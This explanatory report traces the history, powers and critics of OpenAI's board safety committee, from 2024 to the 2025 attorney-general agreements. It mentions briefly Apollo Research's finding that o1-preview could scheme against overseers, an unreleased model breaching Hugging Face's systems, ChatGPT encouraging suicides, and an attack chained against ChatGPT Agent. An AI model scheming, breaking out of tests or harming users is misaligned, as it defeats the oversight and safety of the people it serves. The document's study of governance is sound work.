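# OpenAI's independent board safety committee and its power to delay model releases

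## How the safety committee began and what OpenAI announced in September 2024

The board of directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise on safety. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and would have authority to hold back a new AI model on safety grounds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would no longer be a member.

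### Background

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. It was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025 and is now the OpenAI Foundation. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm. Time described the nonprofit board's task as keeping that arm to the mission of building artificial general intelligence (a system that surpasses humans in most respects) safely and for broad benefit. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors revolted, Altman soon returned, and directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever resigned.

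Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, both left the company in May 2024. The team's job was to work out how people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after creating it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024). Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

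On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced the new committee and disclosed in the same post that it had begun training its next frontier model. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, chaired the committee. The other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five members of staff joined them: Aleksander Madry (head of preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist). Altman and the five staff made up six of the nine members, so most of the committee worked for the company whose safety it was reviewing (IT Brew, *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, 2024). The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, but it had no stated power to make decisions itself.

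Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. Schulman left OpenAI in August (Fortune, 2024), and two days after that report OpenAI appointed Kolter to both the board and the committee (OpenAI, 2024). Meanwhile, US senators had written to the company about its governance and safety testing and asked for answers by 13 August.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

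OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the version in force in September 2024, contains the company's rules for measuring dangerous capabilities. Under it, a decision starts with the staff who run the tests. They score a model in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical in each area, once without safeguards and once with them.

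The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership. The group weighs the evidence and sends a recommendation to leadership, with a copy to the board. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision. They may also decide without the group, which OpenAI explicitly said has no ability to "filibuster". The board can then review the decision, reverse it or order a different course. On paper, one fixed rule limits everyone's discretion by allowing OpenAI to deploy only models that score medium or below with safeguards in place.

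The board's power to overrule Altman on a release therefore predates the committee. Bloomberg Law reported it at the time in *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). The 2023 rules gave no role to a safety committee because none existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as revised in April 2025, adds that role. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees leadership's decisions.

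The o1 models are a good example of this chain because OpenAI disclosed that the committee had reviewed them in the same post that announced the committee's power to delay releases. OpenAI had trained o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, to reason at length before answering. On 12 September, OpenAI (2024) published the models' system card, a document describing their capabilities, risks and safety tests.

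In biology, experts judged o1-preview's answers, with safeguards off, more accurate than those of human experts 72% of the time. OpenAI concluded that the models could help specialists plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable a novice to do so, and rated them medium risk. It also rated them medium risk for persuasion. In a test based on a Reddit debating forum, o1-preview's arguments, with safeguards on, had about an 82% chance of being judged more persuasive than a randomly chosen human's. OpenAI rated the models low risk for hacking and autonomy. The final o1-preview solved 43% of high-school-level security challenges, none at college level and about 7% at professional level.

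The Safety Advisory Group rated both models medium overall. It gave the versions with safeguards the same rating as those without, "to err on the side of caution". Medium was the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model, so o1 passed.

Outside groups had also tested the models, under some time pressure. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had an earlier version for a week, received o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the system card came out. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, found that o1-preview had the basic abilities for simple scheming, meaning gaming its overseers to reach a goal. Apollo did not think the model could do catastrophic harm that way, but recommended monitoring for scheming when the model worked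 as an agent in high-stakes settings.

This gave a board committee enough to ask about, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. OpenAI's system card included the advisory group's rating but no account of management's decision and no mention of the committee. Four days later, on 16 September, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the criteria for o1's launch and the results of the safety tests. It did not give the review's date or outcome, or say whether the review came before the launch. OpenAI was still writing about the independent committee in the future tense, so the old committee, which included Altman, most likely reviewed o1.

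### Who was in and who was out

The committee's 90 days ended on 26 August. Three weeks later, OpenAI published the result in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which is the company's summary and not the committee's own text. In May, OpenAI had promised to report publicly only on the recommendations it adopted, so any recommendations the board rejected have not been made public.

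The post lists four members. Kolter, the chair, heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. D'Angelo is co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Nakasone is a retired general, and Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo has been a director since 2018 and was the only one of the four on the board when it fired Altman. The other three joined in 2024.

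Altman's exit from the committee made the headlines, but OpenAI's post did not mention it. The post names neither Altman nor Taylor and does not say that anyone was stepping down, so readers had to compare the new list of members with the old one. ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024) noted the omission and credited the news site TechCrunch with concluding that Altman had left. Time reported his departure as fact and added that Taylor and several of the company's technical and policy experts were also leaving the committee. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that OpenAI was "announcing" Altman's removal, although the post did not do so.

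### The power to delay

OpenAI set out all of the committee's power in one sentence of the announcement. Company leadership will brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee will oversee launches "along with the full board", which includes having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

The phrase "along with the full board" is ambiguous. It could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a launch on their own, in which case the committee's four members, none of them an OpenAI executive, could stop one over Altman's objection. Or it could mean that the two must act together, so the committee would need the board's agreement. Altman had left the committee but was still a director, so under this second reading he could still take part in the board's decision. OpenAI did not indicate which it meant. Even under the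 first reading, the board may be able to overrule the committee, since a board can ordinarily overrule a committee it creates and nothing in the post rules that out.

OpenAI's later descriptions did not settle who could delay a release. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave that authority to the committee and left out the full board. Two months later, in the revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that the committee can review decisions and demand information, while "the Board may reverse a decision". OpenAI had now described the authority in three different ways in seven months. The written agreements followed in October 2025.

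Management briefs the committee on models that management itself wants to launch. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments, reports of monitoring after release, and "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. These would help, but those teams work for management too, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention any right for the committee to commission its own tests or hire its own experts.

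OpenAI's post left out other details entirely. OpenAI did not specify a trigger, such as a risk score or a dissent from the Safety Advisory Group, that would oblige the committee to consider a delay. It gave no voting rule, so it is unclear whether a launch would go ahead if the four members split evenly. It also did not say who would judge whether a concern had been "addressed" if the committee delayed a model and management came back with a fix. Nor did OpenAI commit to publishing the committee's decisions, so the committee could delay a release, or decline to, without anyone outside the company learning of it.

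The September 2024 announcement gave the committee, which had previously made recommendations, the power to delay releases. This was a smaller change for OpenAI as a whole, because since December 2023 the full board had been able to reverse any release decision and order a different course, which is a broader power than delay. The main change was that a small group without the chief executive now had the job of reviewing each major launch. Before that, the power had belonged to the full board, which might or might not take an interest.

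### What "independent" could mean

All four members of the independent committee were directors of OpenAI. In corporate governance, directors usually count as independent if they do not work for the company's management, and a board's audit committee is independent in the same sense. The September change made the safety committee independent by that standard. Six of the original nine members, including Altman, had been OpenAI employees, and none of the four remaining members were.

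The committee was still not independent of the board, because its members sat on it, and the post mentions no separate budget, staff or legal counsel for them. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* described the new body as "(almost) independent", which seems about right. ETCentric applied a stricter test, under which independent overseers have no financial ties to the company, and pointed out that board members are generally paid. Former directors and staff had larger objections, questioning whether any body inside OpenAI could resist the pressure for profit.

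Kolter's outside work shows what the looser standard doesn't cover. When OpenAI appointed him in August, it disclosed that he was chief technical advisor to Gray Swan, a startup specializing in AI safety and security. In the o1 system card, OpenAI thanked Gray Swan, among other organizations, for red teaming, which means attacking the models to find their weaknesses. The incoming chair of the committee that reviewed o1's safety results therefore advised one of the firms that had helped to produce them. There is no sign that this affected anything, and someone with Kolter's expertise would find it hard to avoid such connections. Still, the post contains no rule on when a member should step aside.

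### The five recommendations

OpenAI said it was adopting the committee's recommendations in all five areas, but it used "adopting" for measures ranging from work already finished to ideas it was only willing to consider.

1. **Independent governance.** This is the new committee itself, and in the post it is a promise: the committee "will become" independent and "will" receive reports. The o1 review is the only item that OpenAI presented as done. The full board was also to have periodic briefings on safety and security.

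2. **Security.** OpenAI wrote that it was "pursuing" tighter internal segmentation of information, so that fewer employees can reach any given secret, along with more staff for its round-the-clock security operations and continued investment in protecting its research and product infrastructure. This was work in progress, without figures or deadlines. One further idea was only under evaluation: an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for the AI industry, through which companies would warn each other of cyber threats.

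3. **Transparency.** Here OpenAI promised the least. It would "look for more ways" to share and explain its safety work. The rest of the passage is about what it already did, namely publish system cards, with those for GPT-4o and o1-preview as examples. There is no commitment to publish a card for every model or to publish it by the day of release, and nothing about disclosing the committee's own work.

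4. **Outside organizations.** OpenAI had already signed research agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, the two governments' testing bodies, and was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on how scientists can use AI safely in the lab. It was "developing" collaborations with third-party safety organizations. More independent testing of its models, which is what would bear most directly on a decision to delay, was something it would "explore", though both institutes did test a version of the full o1 model before its release that December, as OpenAI (2024) noted. OpenAI also undertook to lead a push for industry-wide safety standards, without describing what leading would involve.

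5. **A single safety framework.** OpenAI had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to work more closely together. What it promised was an integrated safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", based on risk assessments and subject to the committee's approval.

The power to approve criteria, in the fifth item, drew less notice than the power to delay releases, but it may have been the greater power. A delay holds up one model, usually late, when a launch date is set and customers are waiting, whereas the criteria apply to every later model and can be approved before any particular launch is in dispute. OpenAI set no date for the framework.

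## How critics and former staff responded, and what became of the other four recommendations

Few people outside the press responded to the committee itself in the autumn of 2024. Former directors and staff said a good deal about OpenAI in those weeks, but mostly about the company's conduct or self-regulation in general.

### Responses to the committee

Peters wrote in The Verge article *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee's members also sat on OpenAI's wider board, so it was unclear how independent the committee was. Peters compared it with Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that includes no Meta directors and whose rulings on what users may post can bind the company.

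The comparison with Meta's Oversight Board is fair, but it partly favors OpenAI. OpenAI's directors are less independent of management than Oversight Board members, but they have more power over it because they choose the chief executive. OpenAI's board had used that power ten months earlier to dismiss Altman. This is a reason to make the board responsible for safety oversight, although Altman's return within days is also a reason not to rely on it.

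Morris was more favorable, describing the new powers as a big change from a few months before and Altman's removal from the committee as an apparent response to concerns about conflicts of interest. TIME's *Why Sam Altman Is Leaving OpenAI’s Safety Committee* was less favorable and pointed out that OpenAI had tried independent oversight before, with a nonprofit board that was already "majority independent". It also quoted Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who resigned after Altman's firing, as saying that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable". They wrote that in the Economist in May, four months before the announcement, so they were not responding to the new committee.

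OpenAI argued that the committee would strengthen a system that already worked. In the announcement, it cited its published system cards, outside red teaming and new agreements with government testers, and said it valued the "crucial role" the committee would play. It did not discuss whether directors could be independent enough.

The fullest expert response was *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), by Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Caputo argued that board oversight fails unless the people below the board are also independent. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the rules don't protect them from removal. They also rotate every year, which leaves little time to build institutional memory. If the staff who test a model see a danger and the group disagrees, the group can recommend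 doing nothing. The board learns about risks through these same people, so the information it would need to overrule the chief executive comes from staff whom the chief executive controls.

Caputo modeled the remedy on US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed by a president only for cause. OpenAI's board would ratify appointments to the advisory group, whose members would have similar protection from removal and funding that did not depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepted that this would slow decisions and divert resources from useful products. Caputo also praised AI companies for experimenting with governance at all, and argued that government regulation would be necessary even if they adopted all of these changes.

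This objection is harder to answer than the one about board seats, because it would apply even if all four committee members were independent and conscientious. OpenAI had promised them regular contact with safety and security staff, a second source of information that Caputo did not discuss. But in 2025 the company moved further towards relying on the advisory group. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the group, and defended the one-year terms of the group's leaders as a balance between continuity and "fresh and timely perspectives".

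Nathan Calvin, a sharp critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee in November 2025, particularly if it could hire staff, according to Fortune (2025).

### The Senate hearing and the departures

On 17 September 2024, a day after the announcement, four former insiders of AI companies testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Two of them, Toner and William Saunders, had been at OpenAI. Saunders had resigned in February after three years as a researcher there. Neither mentioned the new committee in written testimony, which they had probably finished before the announcement. The senators who questioned them about OpenAI's safety procedures did not ask about the committee either.

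Helen Toner's testimony bears on whether such a committee could work. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, asked what she had in mind. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, her first example was a deployment safety board that OpenAI had set up to coordinate with Microsoft on the safety of products using OpenAI's models. Toner said that in the deployment safety board's early days, Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. OpenAI's largest partner had therefore bypassed an existing internal body that was supposed to approve releases beforehand.

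Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Answering a question from Blumenthal, he said the company would start telling customers a product would ship by a certain date, and the amount of safety work then depended on the time left. Toner made the same complaint in her written testimony, but about some AI companies in general. If they are right, the committee would have to use its power to delay releases when the pressure to ship was greatest.

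Neither witness thought a better internal structure would be enough. Saunders attached an open letter in which he and other current and former employees of AI companies argued that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not a sufficient answer to the companies' financial incentives. Both witnesses wanted government to require outside testing or audits and to protect whistleblowers.

Toner also called the idea behind OpenAI's Preparedness Framework good, provided the company carried it out. Senator Josh Hawley then read Altman's earlier testimony to her, which said that OpenAI conducts extensive testing and brings in external experts before releasing any new system. Toner said that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but she asked how much testing is enough, who decides, and what incentives they have.

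Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was also disbanding Brundage's team and moving its staff to other teams. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and cited limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. But Brundage also called OpenAI "an exciting place for many kinds of work" and welcomed its growing investment in safety culture, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. These comments were about the company and the industry, and can't easily be read as a judgment of the committee.

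In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026) eventually asked whether the board or the company had rejected or failed to implement any of the committee's recommendations. OpenAI had published only the recommendations it adopted. The later record at least partly shows whether it implemented the four other than independent governance.

### Security

Saunders had described the kind of weakness that tighter segmentation of information should reduce. He testified that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said this was hard to fix because OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt secure systems that would slow its researchers down. Segmentation also slows researchers down, because it keeps colleagues from seeing each other's work. Without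 figures from OpenAI, outsiders have little basis for measuring progress on segmentation or security staffing. The company could also keep its promise to evaluate an industry centre for sharing threat information without a centre ever opening.

The clearest evidence about OpenAI's security comes from August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was keeping many research workloads paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI had evidently concluded that its existing protections were too weak for its strongest models. That does not prove it neglected the 2024 measures, because segmentation mainly protects secrets from people rather than containing a model that breaks out of a test.

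### Transparency

OpenAI had promised only to look for more ways to explain its safety work, and seven months later it was struggling to maintain its existing disclosures. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company had committed to publishing safety results for frontier models when it launched them, so by its own classification it did not break that commitment with GPT-4.1. Obsolete noted that earlier in 2025 OpenAI had released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the safety report on it. OpenAI called deep research a frontier model in that report, so by the same standard the delay broke the commitment.

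The day after the GPT-4.1 release, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and cited deep research as a past example. It has since issued system cards for major models, including o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. But the promise covers only models that OpenAI itself classifies as frontier.

OpenAI was less open about the people involved. It removed its head of preparedness in July 2024 without a public announcement. The successor quietly stepped down in early 2025, and OpenAI spread the preparedness work across several teams. The framework it published that April did not name the Safety Advisory Group's members. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal led the group, but declined to comment on Altman's departure from the committee. Even staff could find the system hard to follow. One former employee told the newsletter, "I could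 never really tell what we had promised ..."

### Outside testing

OpenAI had promised to "explore" further independent testing, and it did more than that. At the 2024 hearing, Toner had called OpenAI's new agreement with the US AI Safety Institute excellent in principle, but said its success would depend on details such as timing and access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outside assessors of o3 received both early versions and the final launch candidates. The assessors included the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

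Some of this work made products safer. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined several weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, into a working attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of hacking, deception, long-running autonomous work and the planning of laboratory experiments. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. Outside testing continued into 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, which used pre-release versions for comparison.

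OpenAI's record on testing time was weaker. Obsolete cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and disputed the fairness of such descriptions. OpenAI argued that it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep pace. That argument is reasonable for small updates, but automated tests do not help an outside group that needs weeks to understand a new model. Government testing also drew criticism, including in Transformer's April 2026 article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

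A newer approach gives assessors access to the company as well as to a finished model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR did not tie the exercise to a particular release. It wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved which non-public information it could disclose. The embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced in November 2026, take outside access at OpenAI further. Their value to the committee will depend heavily on who settles disputes about access and publication. If management does, it keeps control over what outsiders can find and report. If assessors could take disputes to the committee, its members would have a source of information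 that the chief executive does not control, which Caputo thought the board lacked.

The same recommendation included a promise to lead the push for industry-wide standards. In 2024 OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill that would have required safety protocols from AI developers. By June 2026 its position had changed, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework that would build on state safety laws, with CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

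### A common framework

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 comes closest to the single framework that OpenAI had promised. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) replaces the four risk ratings with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. The framework now tracks risks in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

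The thresholds are clearer than the old ratings, but leadership still judges whether safeguards are sufficient for release. OpenAI also removed persuasion, one of the two areas in which o1 had scored medium, from the framework and now addresses it through its usage rules and its work against misuse. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the competitor's.

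Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was "overall happy" to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". As an example, he said OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of a model given extra training in a dangerous field such as bioengineering. Testing only the standard model may understate what a determined user could get it to do.

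On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, chiefly California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for the company's own decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two overlap and may define catastrophic risk differently. There are good legal reasons for that, but OpenAI now had two frameworks, and the 2024 recommendation was to unify its frameworks.

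In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Axios noted that most of the document dated from 2023.

There is little sign that the committee gave its promised approval to these rules. The 2025 framework gave the committee oversight of leadership's decisions about safeguards, but OpenAI's announcement of that version thanked internal teams, external researchers and industry peers without mentioning the committee. Axios' account of the 2026 rewrite doesn't mention it either. The committee's members may still have approved the rules in private, since OpenAI never promised to publish their decisions.

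## The 2025 agreements that put the committee's power in writing

Until October 2025, the committee's power to delay a release rested on OpenAI's own announcements, which the company could reword and had reworded. By then, OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and two state attorneys general could object.

### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general protects charitable assets in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

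Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his own investigation had lasted a year and a half.

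Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general would then have lost most of their power over the business. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, explained in *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the attorneys general regulate the charity, so their authority over the company depends on the charity controlling it.

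Whitmer belongs to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The coalition's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still told Bonta that a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations advanced "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

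Keeping the nonprofit in control did not settle how the company would treat safety. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one. Reports then emerged of ChatGPT encouraging suicides and murderous delusions. Obsolete reported that in September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board, calling the deaths "unacceptable" and saying they would enforce the safe deployment of AI as part of the charity's mission. They needed a body inside the nonprofit that could act on safety, and the committee already existed, which is probably why the agreements included it.

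OpenAI and Bonta's office reached their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Neither state would oppose the recapitalization as long as OpenAI kept its commitments.

### What the California memorandum requires

Five of the 28 paragraphs in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) define the committee's position. Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". They may still weigh profit on other matters. This departs from the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance its purpose against shareholders' returns. The restriction is in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend it.

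Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the for-profit arm directly. The new company has its own board, so the nonprofit's committee can give it orders only if the company has agreed to that by contract. The committee also keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board granted it in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, the day before the public announcement. That authority covers "model development and deployment", so it applies well before a launch.

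An approval right should be stronger than a power to delay, because a release has to wait for the committee's approval instead of going ahead unless the committee acts. But the word "effective" may mean that the committee can block a release in practice without signing off on each one. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, and OpenAI has not described that practice.

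Paragraph 11 more plainly gives the committee power to require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore stop the release of a model that has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework. The paragraph also largely settles the ambiguity in the September 2024 announcement, because it gives this authority to the committee without mentioning acting "along with the full board". The nonprofit's board could still reduce the committee's authority later. It would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change, but would not need his consent.

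Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. Kolter, the only director named in the memorandum, can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer. He receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This does not help if management withholds information from the directors themselves, which was Caputo's worry about board oversight. Paragraph 13 helps more because it entitles the nonprofit to reasonable free access to the company's models, research and employees, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable.

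The ban on sitting on both boards applies only to the chair, and the committee's other three members serve on both. Paragraph 14 required one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but that director does not have to join the committee. OpenAI met this deadline about six weeks early, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

Delaware's terms for the committee are nearly the same. In her announcement, Jennings called the committee "a critical decision maker" and asked for two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board. Her count includes Kolter, so it matches California's. Her published list of commitments leaves out the approval right, but the full Delaware statement includes it, according to the coalition's paragraph-by-paragraph comparison. The clearest differences between the two states' terms concern California's own interests, such as keeping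 OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

### From recommending to approving

| Date | What the committee could do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Recommend safety measures to the full board | Nobody outside the board, which was free to reject the advice |
| September 2024 | Delay a release, "along with the full board" | The nonprofit's board, through its control of the business |
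| October 2025 | Approve the company's safety and security actions, require mitigation measures and halt a release | The nonprofit, under its contract with the company, and the attorneys general, under their agreements with OpenAI |

Before 2025, the attorneys general could step in only by arguing that the directors had betrayed the charity's mission, but now they can cite specific promises. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

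In practice, enforcement depends mainly on the two attorneys general, because other ways of enforcing the committee's power look weaker. If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit could sue for breach of contract, but nearly all of its directors would be suing a company they also direct. Whitmer suggested that shareholders with at least 2% of the company could sue if its directors put profit before safety. Few investors would have a reason to do that.

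The memorandum gives Bonta's office meetings twice a year with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee and every quarter with senior people from the company. It does not require any with the Safety and Security Committee. Bonta also has legal powers outside the memorandum. When he sued over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, he relied on unfair-competition and nuisance law (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

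The committee's legal position improved, but the nonprofit's weakened. The nonprofit once had authority over everything the business did. It can now overrule the company on safety and security and appoint and remove the company's directors, but it no longer manages the rest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The signatories included Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and helped organize the coalition's letters.

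### The documents nobody outside can read

OpenAI has published neither the board's consent of 15 September 2024 nor the contract between the nonprofit and the company, the two documents that would show how far the committee's power goes. OpenAI must give the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general, so at least one regulator should be able to check it.

The consent or the contract may specify details missing from the 2024 announcement, such as how the committee votes. In November 2025 the coalition asked OpenAI to release the consent. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) said that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval right, "including whether it remains in place". It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

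Kolter told the Associated Press within days of the announcement that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than the memorandum's power to "require" measures. Kolter may just have chosen the word loosely in an interview, but if it described the committee's usual practice, the difference matters because the approval right is tied to that practice. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

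### Objections to the new structure

Critics objected most to the overlap between the boards. When the recapitalization closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Hedley told Obsolete that this seriously weakened the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, since the directors would be hiring and firing themselves. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," said Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work well. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, but wanted to see who its members would be and how they were connected to OpenAI. The company did not answer CalMatters' questions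 about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

Todor Markov, another former employee, offered a partial defense, telling Obsolete that the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Paragraph 8 strengthens this defense because it gives a director the same duty on both boards in matters of safety and security. The memorandum also requires annual training for directors who serve on both, although the company's own chief compliance officer helps deliver it.

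A written duty does not remove the pressure on directors who spend the rest of their time helping the company grow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's brief firing of Altman was at least an attempt to do so.

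Shareholders can also remove members of the company's board by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of them in any twelve months. The rule about the chair has a practical advantage here, because it keeps Kolter off that board and such a vote can't remove him. The committee's other members could lose their seats on the company's board, but not on the nonprofit's.

Neither the memorandum nor OpenAI has defined "safety and security", though both the committee's approval right and the directors' duty to consider only the mission depend on the phrase. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, said the committee could put almost any condition on releases if it were free to define the phrase itself. Kolter read the phrase broadly, telling the Associated Press that the committee's concerns ranged from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

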